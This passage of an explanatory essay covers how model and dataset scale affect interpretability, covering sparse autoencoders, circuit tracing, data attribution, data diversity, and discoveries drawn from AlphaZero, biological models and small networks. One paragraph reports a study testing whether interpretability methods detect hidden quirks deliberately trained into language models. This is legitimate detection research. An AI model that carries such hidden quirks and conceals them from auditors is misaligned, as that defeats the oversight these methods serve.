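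Sparse autoencoders also have problems that a bigger dictionary doesn't necessarily solve. Barez and colleagues list several in their survey:

- **Splitting:** one feature breaks up into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, so there may be no single correct list.
- **Absorption:** a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature for words that start with S, for example, might stay silent on "short" because a separate feature for that word already covers it.
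- **Instability:** training the autoencoder again from a different random start can produce different features.

Individual neurons may also be more useful than researchers had assumed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* cites recent work in which circuits made of neurons were as small as circuits made of extracted features. In its own test on Gemma 2 2B, the feature circuits were more consistent than the neuron circuits on five of six tasks, but no more specific to each task.

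### Tracing a single answer

Finding features doesn't explain how a model uses them. In 2025 Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, which follows the influence of features through the layers. Researchers first train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a perceptron's output instead of rebuilding their own input. They replace the perceptrons with transcoders to make a more readable copy of the model, then draw a graph of the features that led to one output token.

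For example, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result supports the proposed steps because a model that follows them would change its answer in this way.

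Most answers were harder to explain. The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In tests on a smaller model, the readable copy's predicted next token matched the original's about half the time. To trace a prompt, the researchers add the copy's errors back in as unexplained parts of the graph. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't show why an attention head gave more weight to one word than another.

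These figures measure different things in models from 2024 and 2025, so they can't be combined to estimate how well anyone understands the largest models of 2026. Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems. Longer answers also make the task harder, because each graph explains one token and today's models often write thousands of tokens to solve a problem. Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

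### Whether AI can do the interpreting

Human labour is already a limit for small networks. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that having people test all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, or around $3.60 per unit. At that price, testing 34 million features would cost about $120 million.

Language models can do much of this work more cheaply. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in the multilayer perceptrons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from the description alone, and OpenAI scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real activations. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. Automation let OpenAI cover the whole network, but most of the descriptions were poor. The neurons may have had no simple meaning, or GPT-4 may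 have failed to find one.

Newer systems automate more of the process. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that coordinates other programs to extract features, propose explanations and test them. Automated scoring can also replace some human judgments. The SemanticLens study checked its computed measures on tasks that human participants also did, and the measures often did better.

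Explaining a circuit is harder than labelling a feature, because the explanation has to cover how the parts work together. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gave agents a circuit that researchers had already located and examples of its inputs and outputs. The agents had to assign a role to each component and describe what the whole circuit did. In one case, both language models tested recovered the main structure, which moves the numbers in a calculation to where they are needed. One of them, Claude, also explained components that the circuit did not need.

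Such agents could reduce the hours people spend on each circuit, but someone still has to check their answers. The choice of agent can also change the results considerably, as it did when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had language models explain single weights.

Agents may also do well on famous circuits by recalling descriptions of them from training data. For example, researchers have published detailed accounts of the John and Mary circuit, so an agent may be able to give the role of each head without working it out. The test would then overestimate how well the agent could explain a new model whose circuits nobody has described. Researchers can avoid this by using unpublished circuits and requiring the agent to predict the effect of changing a component.

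## Whether bigger datasets make models more opaque

Extra training data doesn't add parameters to a network, so if a bigger dataset makes a model more opaque, it must do so in some other way.

Critics of indiscriminate data collection say that nobody knows what is in the largest datasets, that these datasets are full of chance or biased patterns, and that researchers use them as a substitute for theory.

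### Knowing what a dataset contains

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet that answers standard questions, such as who collected the data, how they did it and what they left out. This works well for a collection assembled deliberately, but people who copy a large part of the web may not know the answers. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a filtered copy of web pages that Google had used to train language models. They found a lot of text from patents and US military websites, output from translation programs, and questions from benchmarks used to test models. The filter for offensive words had also removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities.

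Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Searching the data itself can show whether a particular passage was included, which a summary can't. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often about 10,000 names and terms appeared in the roughly 2 trillion tokens behind the OLMo language models. The search took about a day on 900 processors.

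They could do this because OLMo's training data are public. Most leading developers keep theirs secret, which is a bigger obstacle to outsiders than the amount of text. If a model's weights are public, outsiders can recover a little information about its training data. Merullo and colleagues estimated how often a model had encountered a term from the way it represented related facts, and their method had a low error even on a second model trained on different data.

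### Tracing an output to its training data

Someone who knows what a dataset contains may still not know which parts led to a particular answer. OLMoTrace searches the training data for phrases that appear word for word in a model's output. It uses a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. A program can search this list by repeatedly halving it, so finding a phrase takes about 20 steps in a million tokens and 40 in a trillion. A much bigger dataset is therefore barely harder to search this way, although it takes more storage.

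Barez and colleagues describe a short biography of Celine Dion in which OLMoTrace found several phrases copied from the training text. They warn that such matches don't explain how a model combined information from several sources.

Influence functions address a different question: how would the output change if one training example had counted slightly more? The estimate is

influence = −∇M · H⁻¹ · ∇L

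∇L describes how the loss on the training example changes with each parameter. ∇M describes how the quantity being explained, such as the loss on one answer, changes with each parameter. H is a table of second derivatives, and its inverse is used to estimate how far the parameters would move, as limited by the rest of the training data. If M is the loss on an answer, a negative influence means giving the example more weight would make that answer more likely.

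This method can find training examples that share no wording with the output. In one case, a model had to translate into Chinese a paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog. The method picked out a training document that alternated between English and Chinese sentences about a singer's career.

H is far too large to calculate in full. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H alone has a trillion entries. An approximation called K-FAC replaces that part with two tables of a million entries each. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used a refinement of K-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters, though they searched only some of the training data.

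Other methods avoid H altogether. TracIn uses saved copies of the model from different points in training. For each copy, it estimates how much a training step on one example would have reduced the loss on the output:

reduction ≈ learning rate × (∇L of the output · ∇L of the example)

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a product of 3, the loss falls by about 0.03. TracIn adds up these reductions, but it can miss what happened between the saved copies. A more direct method, called datamodels, trains many models on random subsets of the data and uses regression to estimate what each example contributed. This takes far too much computation for a large language model.

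More data makes the influence of each training example harder to measure. The program has to calculate the loss gradient, ∇L, for every example it considers, so the computation grows in proportion to the dataset. Each example's estimated effect also shrinks. Removing one of n examples changes its weight in the average loss by 1/n, so in a dataset 1,000 times larger the estimated effect is 1,000 times smaller. Barez and colleagues report that approximation errors build up over training and that results vary between training runs, for instance when the order of the data changes. They don't consider the problem solved for the largest models. Some researchers now trace a feature inside the model, instead of a single answer, back to the training data.

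### Patterns that arise by chance

In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2017), Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo argued that any large enough dataset must contain meaningless regularities. Among other tools, they used a theorem that Bartel van der Waerden proved in 1927. For example, if someone colours each number from 1 to 9 red or blue, three equally spaced numbers will always have the same colour.

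With eight numbers, colouring 1, 4, 5 and 8 red and the others blue leaves no three equally spaced numbers the same colour. But if 9 is red, then 1, 5 and 9 match, and if 9 is blue, then 3, 6 and 9 match. Longer patterns become unavoidable in longer lists. Four equally spaced numbers must match in any list of 35, five in any list of 178 and six in any list of 1,132. These patterns appear because of the length of the list, whatever the colours represent. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it would also appear in randomly generated data, and they conclude that most correlations in very large datasets are spurious.

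The theorem is correct but is a weak objection to deep learning. The patterns it guarantees are tiny compared with the lists that contain them, and nothing guarantees that they continue. A network that relied on one would do badly on new data, and developers routinely test how networks perform on new data.

The effect of enlarging a dataset also depends on whether it gains variables or examples. Among 1,000 unrelated variables there are 499,500 pairs, and with 100 examples the strongest correlation between any two is likely to be about 0.45 by chance. Adding variables makes such chance correlations more common, while adding more examples of the same kind weakens them. With 10,000 examples, the strongest would be only about 0.05.

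### Why a bigger sample can mislead more

Biased patterns don't fade as examples accumulate. In 2018 the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed that the error of an average taken from part of a population is exactly

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the population size and n is the sample size. σ measures how much people's answers vary, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether they are in the sample. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

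In 2021 Valerie Bradley, Meng and colleagues applied this formula in *Nature* to surveys that asked US adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. A survey by Facebook and the Delphi research group collected about 250,000 responses a week, and in May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks overestimated it by 14 points. A poll by Axios and Ipsos with about 1,000 responses a week gave reliable estimates because its organisers had recruited a more representative group.

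A tiny bias produced the largest error. Roughly 60 percent of adults had received a dose, so σ is about 0.49. With about 255 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square-root term is about 32. The formula then gives a 17-point error if ρ is just 0.011. A random sample of fewer than ten people would typically have been as accurate.

The large sample made matters worse by making the estimate look precise. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 points, and one of 250,000 has a margin of about 0.2. The additional 249,000 responses reduced only this chance error. If the Facebook survey had stopped at 1,000 responses with the same bias, it would have been just as wrong, but its users would have had more reason to doubt it.

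The researchers could calculate ρ only because the government had counted vaccinations. Language model developers have no comparable data on what people in general believe or how they write. If they add more pages from the same websites, their model will reproduce those sites' biases more precisely, and test data from the same sites won't reveal those biases.

A model can be biased without being opaque, though. A list of three rules can be biased and completely readable, and its readers would have a better chance of spotting the bias. This is one reason to want readable models when nobody can check the data.

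Extra data may also leave it unclear what a model has learned. Suppose every training picture shows either a red circle or a blue square. A network could learn to tell them apart by colour or by shape, and a million more such pictures wouldn't favour either, though a single labelled red square would. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) analyses a simplified version of this problem. It proves that if a first model uses only colour, a second model trained to disagree with it on pictures that combine the features differently will use only shape. The proof depends on having such pictures.

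### Whether data can replace theory

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, argued in *The End of Theory* that enormous datasets would make the scientific method obsolete. He claimed that with enough data, scientists could look for correlations without first proposing a hypothesis or a mechanism.

Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, replies that nobody can learn from data without theory. Machine learning generalizes from a limited number of cases. This always requires assumptions that the cases don't supply, as Scorzato also argues. The no-free-lunch theorems support this claim. Suppose someone must predict the digit that follows 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. If every possible sequence of 0s and 1s is equally likely, the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1. Observing a million more digits wouldn't help. A prediction can do better than chance only if some sequences are more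 likely than others, and the data alone can't establish that.

Andrews uses AlphaFold 2 to show where a successful system relies on theory. Its developers gave it sets of related protein sequences because amino acids that change together in evolution are often in contact in the folded protein. They designed its architecture specifically for predicting protein structure, and they penalised predictions that violated the known geometry of chemical bonds.

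Andrews' example of failure comes from biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. A popular method compresses these measurements to a few dozen dimensions and then to two, and researchers look for groups of cells in the resulting picture. Its supporters recommend it because it seems to need little human input. In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested the method on data whose simple shape they already knew. It obscured that shape and created groups that didn't exist.

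Two hand-picked cases can't show that projects succeed because their researchers are open about their theories. Andrews also defines theory broadly enough to include any knowledge or concept of the subject. Anderson could accept that scientists need theory in this sense and still claim that large datasets let them do without detailed hypotheses. Weather-forecasting networks seem to support him, since some of their developers used almost no meteorology.

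But theory had already shaped the data used to train Pangu-Weather and GraphCast. Those historical records combine measurements with the output of a conventional physical model, which fills in places where nobody took a reading. Andrews similarly argues that people who train machine learning models on existing datasets often rely on other people's earlier interpretive work. Believing that data are free of assumptions contributes to opacity, because researchers who believe this have no reason to write any assumptions down, so their readers can't check them.

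### More varied levels, more readable features

None of this establishes that more data makes a network harder to interpret. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues found that the right kind of data can make a network easier to interpret. They trained convolutional networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so the researchers could choose how many each network trained on. A network can replay a level any number of times, so the number of levels determines how varied its training is, not how long it lasts.

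They tried seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each. From a middle layer of each network, they extracted eight features. Two researchers then judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the network's expected success made sense. For example, a feature that responded to background scenery should have had no effect.

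| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The figures are averages over both networks and, for the features, both researchers. All the networks completed more than 99 percent of the levels they had trained on. A network trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasted, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. A network trained on many levels couldn't rely on memorisation and had to recognise buzzsaws, enemies and coins.

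Hilton and colleagues propose that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction when, and only when, the training data are varied at that level. They call this explanation the diversity hypothesis. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but draws them with only a few visual patterns. As the hypothesis predicts, the researchers found interpretable features for objects, while the earliest layers seemed mostly to have memorised combinations of colours.

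The team also tested its interpretation of the main network by editing the weights to make the network blind to buzzsaws. The edited network lost 12.76 percent of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37 percent, and its other failures barely changed. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the unedited network lost 32.2 percent. The network therefore did use the feature the team had identified, but it also had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the team hadn't found.

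The scores are less reliable than the trend suggests. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 percent. The researchers weren't told the number of levels but could sometimes guess it, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues also varied how the game's objects were drawn, but this didn't improve their attempts to generate pictures of what each feature detects. They consider the hypothesis "highly unproven".

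Even across 100,000 levels, the coin's position never varied from the end of the level. When other researchers later moved the coin, agents trained on the usual levels often ran past it to the end. In training, reaching the coin and reaching the end had always gone together, like colour and shape in the example of the red circles and blue squares.

### When a network stops memorising

Hilton and colleagues thought that variety helps because it stops networks from memorising. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can work in a network small enough to draw. The network was the same kind of toy network that Elhage and colleagues used, and it compressed 10,000 features into two dimensions. Each feature was absent from 99.9 percent of examples.

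When the network had few training examples, the arrows representing its features formed a confusing scatter, but the plotted training examples sat at the corners of a regular polygon. The network had given each example its own direction and had learned no general features. When trained on a large dataset, it represented five of the features as a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. A person looking for general features would therefore find the network trained on less data much harder to read.

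In a later note, *Finite Data Intermediate Regime*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan estimate that the network can memorise up to about 1,000 examples and starts to learn general features at about 10,000. In between, they couldn't at first tell what the network was doing. For a while, extra data also made its predictions on new examples worse.

Adam Jermyn replicated the work of Henighan and colleagues and found that the network learned general features once each had appeared about ten times. A feature present in one out of 1,000 examples therefore requires a dataset of about 10,000. Jermyn also added repeated copies of a single example to a dataset of 30,000. With five copies, the network gave that example its own direction and represented only four general features instead of five. So a few duplicates can displace a more useful feature, even in a large dataset.

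Transformers show a similar competition. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied models that must work out a task from examples in their input. As the number of training tasks grew, the models took longer to memorise them, but the time they took to form a circuit that could handle new tasks stayed about the same. With enough tasks, the general circuit formed first. There was also a second threshold, probably because a model can store only a limited number of separate tasks.

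However, variety may only delay memorising. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that models with enough tasks to generalise still moved closer to the memorised solution as training continued. These experiments also measured what the models learned, not whether people found them easier to understand.

### How much data is redundant

If variety matters more than amount, developers should be able to discard a lot of repetitive data. Choudhary, DeCost and colleagues tested this on large collections of calculated material properties. *On the redundancy in large material datasets* (2023) reports that they could remove up to 95 percent of the training data with little effect on predictions for similar materials. The redundant entries belonged to types of material that were already over-represented. Predictions for unfamiliar materials were much worse, and keeping the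 redundant entries didn't improve them. The team could also build much smaller but equally informative datasets by using a model's uncertainty to choose which materials to add.

*Surprisingly High Redundancy in Electronic Structure Data Across Materials* (2025) found that a tenth of the data gave nearly the same accuracy in a related problem, predicting how electrons are distributed. It also warns against discarding too many easy examples, because the remaining data may no longer cover the full range of materials. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FUSION*, found that removing up to 8 percent of a materials dataset sometimes improved predictions, by as much as 12.67 percent for particular models.

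These studies measured accuracy, not interpretability. But a smaller dataset is easier for a person to inspect, and choosing data well can make a readable model competitive. Ghose (2022), in *Data Selection*, used a program that repeatedly samples the training data, trains a small model on the sample, checks the result and adjusts how it picks the next sample.

One test used CART, the 1984 method for building decision trees, to explain how another algorithm had sorted up to 1,000 records into groups. Each tree had just one endpoint per group. CART normally did much worse than two specialised algorithms from 2020 and 2021, but with selected data its average rank was between theirs. The test doesn't show how the trees would do on new records, because they only had to explain the ones they had trained on. Ghose also reports gains for small random forests and for classifiers that compare each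 case with a few typical examples.

Small datasets can help researchers understand large networks too. In *Scaling down Deep Learning*, Greydanus (2020) designed a set of 4,000 training examples, each a wavy line of 40 numbers representing a digit. A convolutional network classified 94 percent of new examples correctly, compared with 68 percent for a network without convolutions. When Greydanus shuffled the 40 positions in the same way for every example, the convolutional network's accuracy fell to 56 percent, while the other network's stayed at 68 percent. This shows that the convolutional network's advantage depended on the order of the points, which would be harder to establish with photographs from the web.

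Interpretability tools also need training data, and the amount matters for some purposes. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that researchers could train sparse autoencoders on substantially less data than they usually do, although adding data kept increasing the chance that two training runs would find the same features. More varied data often improved automated scores for how well people's descriptions could capture the features, while random samples were better for reconstructing the model's activations.

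### Whether amount or variety matters

The best evidence that amount can help comes from how language models store facts. To get from "France" to "Paris", a model passes the input through many nonlinear layers. For some relations, though, a single linear formula gives nearly the same result:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the model's representation of the subject in a middle layer, and o is the final representation from which it predicts the answer. The same W and b have to work for every country and its capital. Merullo and colleagues fitted a formula like this for each of 25 relations, using eight examples per relation. They tested it by editing s, for instance to make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. Their score was the share of these edits that worked.

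The scores had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the two terms of a fact appeared together in the training data. The formula worked almost perfectly once pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B, whether this happened early or late in training. If a relation's pairs appear together 600 times on average, doubling the dataset without changing its mix would raise that to 1,200, enough for the formula to work in OLMo-7B, so more data would give the model a simpler internal structure. The study is correlational and covers only three models, but it contradicts the idea that adding data always makes a model harder to interpret.

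More varied training data can increase memorisation when there are too few examples of each kind. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) kept the number of training shapes fixed and increased the number of categories from 16 to 100, and the models memorised more. One possible reason is that each category had fewer examples. For instance, 10,000 shapes divided evenly would give 625 per category with 16 categories, but 100 per category with 100. This trade-off didn't arise for the CoinRun networks, because every new level rearranged the same few kinds of object.

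The source of the data may matter as well. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested whether interpretability methods could find hidden quirks that researchers had trained into language models. For the same quirk at the same strength, the methods did consistently worse on models trained with synthetic text than on models trained with text from outside sources. Developers who enlarge their datasets with text written by other models may therefore make their models harder to interpret, though this result comes from small additions to finished models, not from their main training.

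Current evidence suggests that a dataset's variety matters more than its size, provided that whatever a model needs to learn appears often enough and in different combinations. More copies of common examples add little, as the materials studies found, but more examples of something rare can help a network form a general feature for it. Image models trained on 400 million pictures were no easier to interpret overall than models trained on one million, possibly because much of the extra data repeated what the smaller set already contained. Nobody has checked whether it did.

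## What discoveries made with large and small models show

If scale reduces scientific understanding, the loss should be visible in what researchers have learned from large models. In several recent cases, we can check what people learned and whether they had to look inside the model to learn it.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that its network represents many concepts that chess players use, although it never trained on human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that players don't already have.

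AlphaZero chooses moves by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. The team picked positions in which two versions of the program from late in training preferred different moves. They compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with weaker ones that it had considered, and looked for a direction v among a layer's activations that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the list of activations for a position in the chosen continuation, and z⁻ is the list for a position at the same depth in a weaker one. The team favoured directions with few nonzero entries. A direction might represent something AlphaZero's moves promoted, such as more active pieces. For something its moves avoided, the team reversed the inequality.

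Most of the directions were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them twice. They first took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest because activations from human games could reconstruct those directions about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games could. This left fewer than 2 percent of the original concepts.

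Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. After a first set, they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
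|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least 0.32. The gain would still probably not be due to chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

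The experiment had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions. The team did use such a control when it taught the early version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions. The team acknowledges that the grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice, and nobody tested whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

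One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, so White could sacrifice the queen a few moves later, which would have lost without the pawn move.

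The researchers had to look inside the network to choose the puzzles, but the grandmasters saw only chess moves. They received no names or definitions for the concepts, and the researchers say their own descriptions may not capture the concepts fully. The grandmasters therefore gained something closer to a skill than a theory. Chess makes this kind of teaching easier because experts are used to learning from examples, and a strong program can evaluate any position.

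### Features in models of proteins and DNA

Some researchers have used sparse autoencoders to search large biological models for features. Elana Simon and James Zou did this with ESM-2, a protein model that learns by filling in missing amino acids. In a single layer, they found up to 2,548 features that matched known biological concepts, such as the places where a protein binds other molecules. These features covered up to 143 concepts. By comparison, at most 46 individual neurons in a layer matched known concepts, and they covered 15.

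One feature responded to a pattern called the Nudix box, including in a protein whose database entry didn't mention it. A second database confirmed that the protein contains the pattern. Looking inside the model therefore corrected a database entry, although biologists already knew the pattern.

The interpretability company Goodfire and the Arc Institute found similar features in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all kinds of life. Some marked the boundaries between the parts of a gene that code for protein and the parts that don't. Another responded to viral DNA inside bacterial genomes and to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a defence against infection.

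Most of these results show that a model has learned something biologists already knew. Researchers need such results to show that their method works, but the most valuable features for discovery would be those that match nothing in the databases. A biologist would have to guess what such a feature represents and design an experiment to test the guess.

Goodfire came closer to a new finding in January 2026 with Prima Mente, a company that studies brain disease. Prima Mente had built a model that could detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. When the researchers investigated how the model did this, they found that it relied heavily on fragment length, which they described as a new class of biomarker. They then built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths and reported that it also worked on a separate group of patients.

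Here, researchers learned what to measure by interpreting the large model, and could then test the measurement without it. But the work identifies a biomarker without explaining why fragment lengths differ in people with Alzheimer's. The lengths can also depend on how laboratories collect and store blood, so the finding needs checking in more hospitals. Researchers were already using fragment lengths to detect cancer, which made this pattern easier to recognise than one nobody had measured.

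### Equations recovered from networks

A formula is easier to take out of a network and reuse than a feature is. Symbolic regression searches for formulas by combining variables with operations such as multiplication and powers, and it favours short, accurate ones. King traces the idea to BACON, a program from the 1970s and 1980s that looked for ratios and products that stayed constant. Kepler's third law is an example of such a constant ratio: the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun divided by the square of its orbital period is the same for every planet. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to orbit it, so the cube and the square are both about 141. For the Earth both are 1, so the ratio is the same.

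Symbolic regression on raw data becomes impractical when there are many variables. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues therefore trained a network first and ran symbolic regression on parts of it. Their network treated a system as a set of objects and calculated a "message" for each pair, which they forced to contain as few numbers as possible. In simulations of objects pulling on one another, the messages turned out to be simple transformations of the forces, and symbolic regression recovered the correct force laws.

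The team then tried a problem without a known answer, predicting the density of a clump of simulated dark matter from the clumps around it. They got a new formula and compared it with the network on clumps kept out of training.

| | Error on training data | Error on the excluded clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate on familiar data but considerably more accurate on unfamiliar data. This is a good reason to extract formulas even when only prediction matters. Still, nobody derived the formula from physics, so it wouldn't meet Rowan and Doostan's standard for an interpretable model.

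In 2022 Pablo Lemos, Cranmer and others applied the method to 30 years of data on the movements of the Sun, planets and large moons. They recovered Newton's law of gravitation and estimated the bodies' masses at the same time. Beisbart summed up this network as "explanation in, explanation out". It could model movement only through equal and opposite forces between pairs of bodies, as Newton's other laws require, so the main thing left to find was how the force depends on mass and distance.

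### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues studied a similar problem in 2025 without building in those laws. They trained a transformer with about 100 million parameters to predict the next positions of planets in millions of simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it a little more to predict the force on a planet, which should be easy for a model that already represents gravity.

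The transformer predicted the forces badly. When the team ran symbolic regression on its predictions, they got a complicated formula that made no physical sense. Repeating the procedure on different samples of solar systems gave different formulas, none of them Newton's. The team concluded that the transformer had learned shortcuts that worked for predicting orbits but didn't carry over to a related problem.

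This is possible because predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the force behind it. When a star is much heavier than its planets, each planet repeats nearly the same ellipse. A network can predict a planet's next position by continuing the ellipse, much as Kepler could before Newton explained why planets move that way. Newton's law becomes useful for predicting other motions, such as the path of a cannonball.

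The experiment shows that near-perfect prediction on new examples of the same kind is poor evidence that a model contains a law worth extracting. It doesn't prove that the transformer had no trace of the law, since some information may be present but hard to use after a little extra training. It also doesn't show that size was the problem. Vafa's team didn't show that a smaller transformer would have learned gravity, and the contrast with Lemos's network has more to do with what the researchers built in.

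AlphaFold raises the same problem in biology. It predicts a protein's final shape, but not the intermediate stages a real protein goes through to reach it. Biologists want to know about those stages partly because some diseases involve proteins that fold incorrectly.

In 2022 Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane tested whether programs that predict protein structure had also learned about folding. They used seven programs to generate possible folding pathways and compared these with experiments. The pathways contained some information about how proteins fold, but a simple rule that ignored the amino acid sequence did better.

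The same year, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found evidence that AlphaFold 2 had learned some physics. They gave it candidate shapes for a protein and withheld the related sequences that it normally relies on. Its confidence scores still identified the most accurate shapes well. Roney and Ovchinnikov suggested that AlphaFold had learned an approximate version of the energy that a protein minimises as it folds. If so, it may have learned roughly which shapes are stable without learning the route a protein takes to reach them. Biologists have learned a great deal from AlphaFold's predicted structures without looking inside it, but the structures alone can't show how proteins fold.

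### Very small networks as models of choice

On 2 July 2025, *Nature* published two papers that used networks of very different sizes to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Li Ji-An and Marcelo Mattar worked on both. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) used the smaller networks. A recurrent network stores numbers in its units and updates them after each event, and most of these networks had between one and four units.

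In one task, a monkey repeatedly chose between two options. One led to a reward more often, and the better option occasionally changed without warning. The network received the monkey's last choice and whether it had earned a reward, then predicted the next choice. The team fitted networks to individual animals and people in six tasks of this kind and compared these networks with the standard models in psychology.

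The tiny networks predicted animals' choices better than every standard model and at least as well as larger networks. They had little memory but more parameters than the standard models. A network with one or two units had 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for the standard models. Ji-An and colleagues argue that memory matters more for understanding than parameter count, because it determines how many quantities a reader has to follow over time.

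With one unit, a reader can plot everything the network does. The network's state is just its current preference,

L = log(probability of option 1 / probability of option 2)

L is the log of the model's predicted odds that the animal will choose option 1. If the predicted probability is 80 percent, L is log 4, or about 1.4. In a standard learning model, plots of how much L changes after each kind of event are straight lines. For one monkey the plots were curved, so how fast it learned depended on how strong its preference already was.

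In a network with two units, the value of an option that yielded no reward drifted towards the value of the other option. Standard models assume that the value an animal assigns to such an option falls towards zero. To check this, the team added the same drift to a standard model, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did. In another task, many animals became nearly indifferent after a reward that followed an unusual event. Among 17 mice, those that showed this effect more strongly also tended to earn more rewards.

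The researchers did need to see inside these networks, and they could because the networks were small. They then expressed what they found as an ordinary equation, which others can test without the network.

But the small networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to beat the standard models, and people in psychology experiments usually complete only 150 to 200. To get a readable network from human data, Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a small one to imitate its predictions for each person. In one mouse task, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. The small networks that predicted people best had 5 to 20 units, too many to plot directly, so the team summarised them with linear formulas.

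### Centaur

The larger model is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, the language model in which Csordás and colleagues found that later layers contributed little to one another. They trained it further on written records of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They kept the original parameters fixed and added roughly 100 million new ones, 0.15 percent of the total.

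Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had kept out of training.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before further training | 0.58 | 56% |
| Standard psychological models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |

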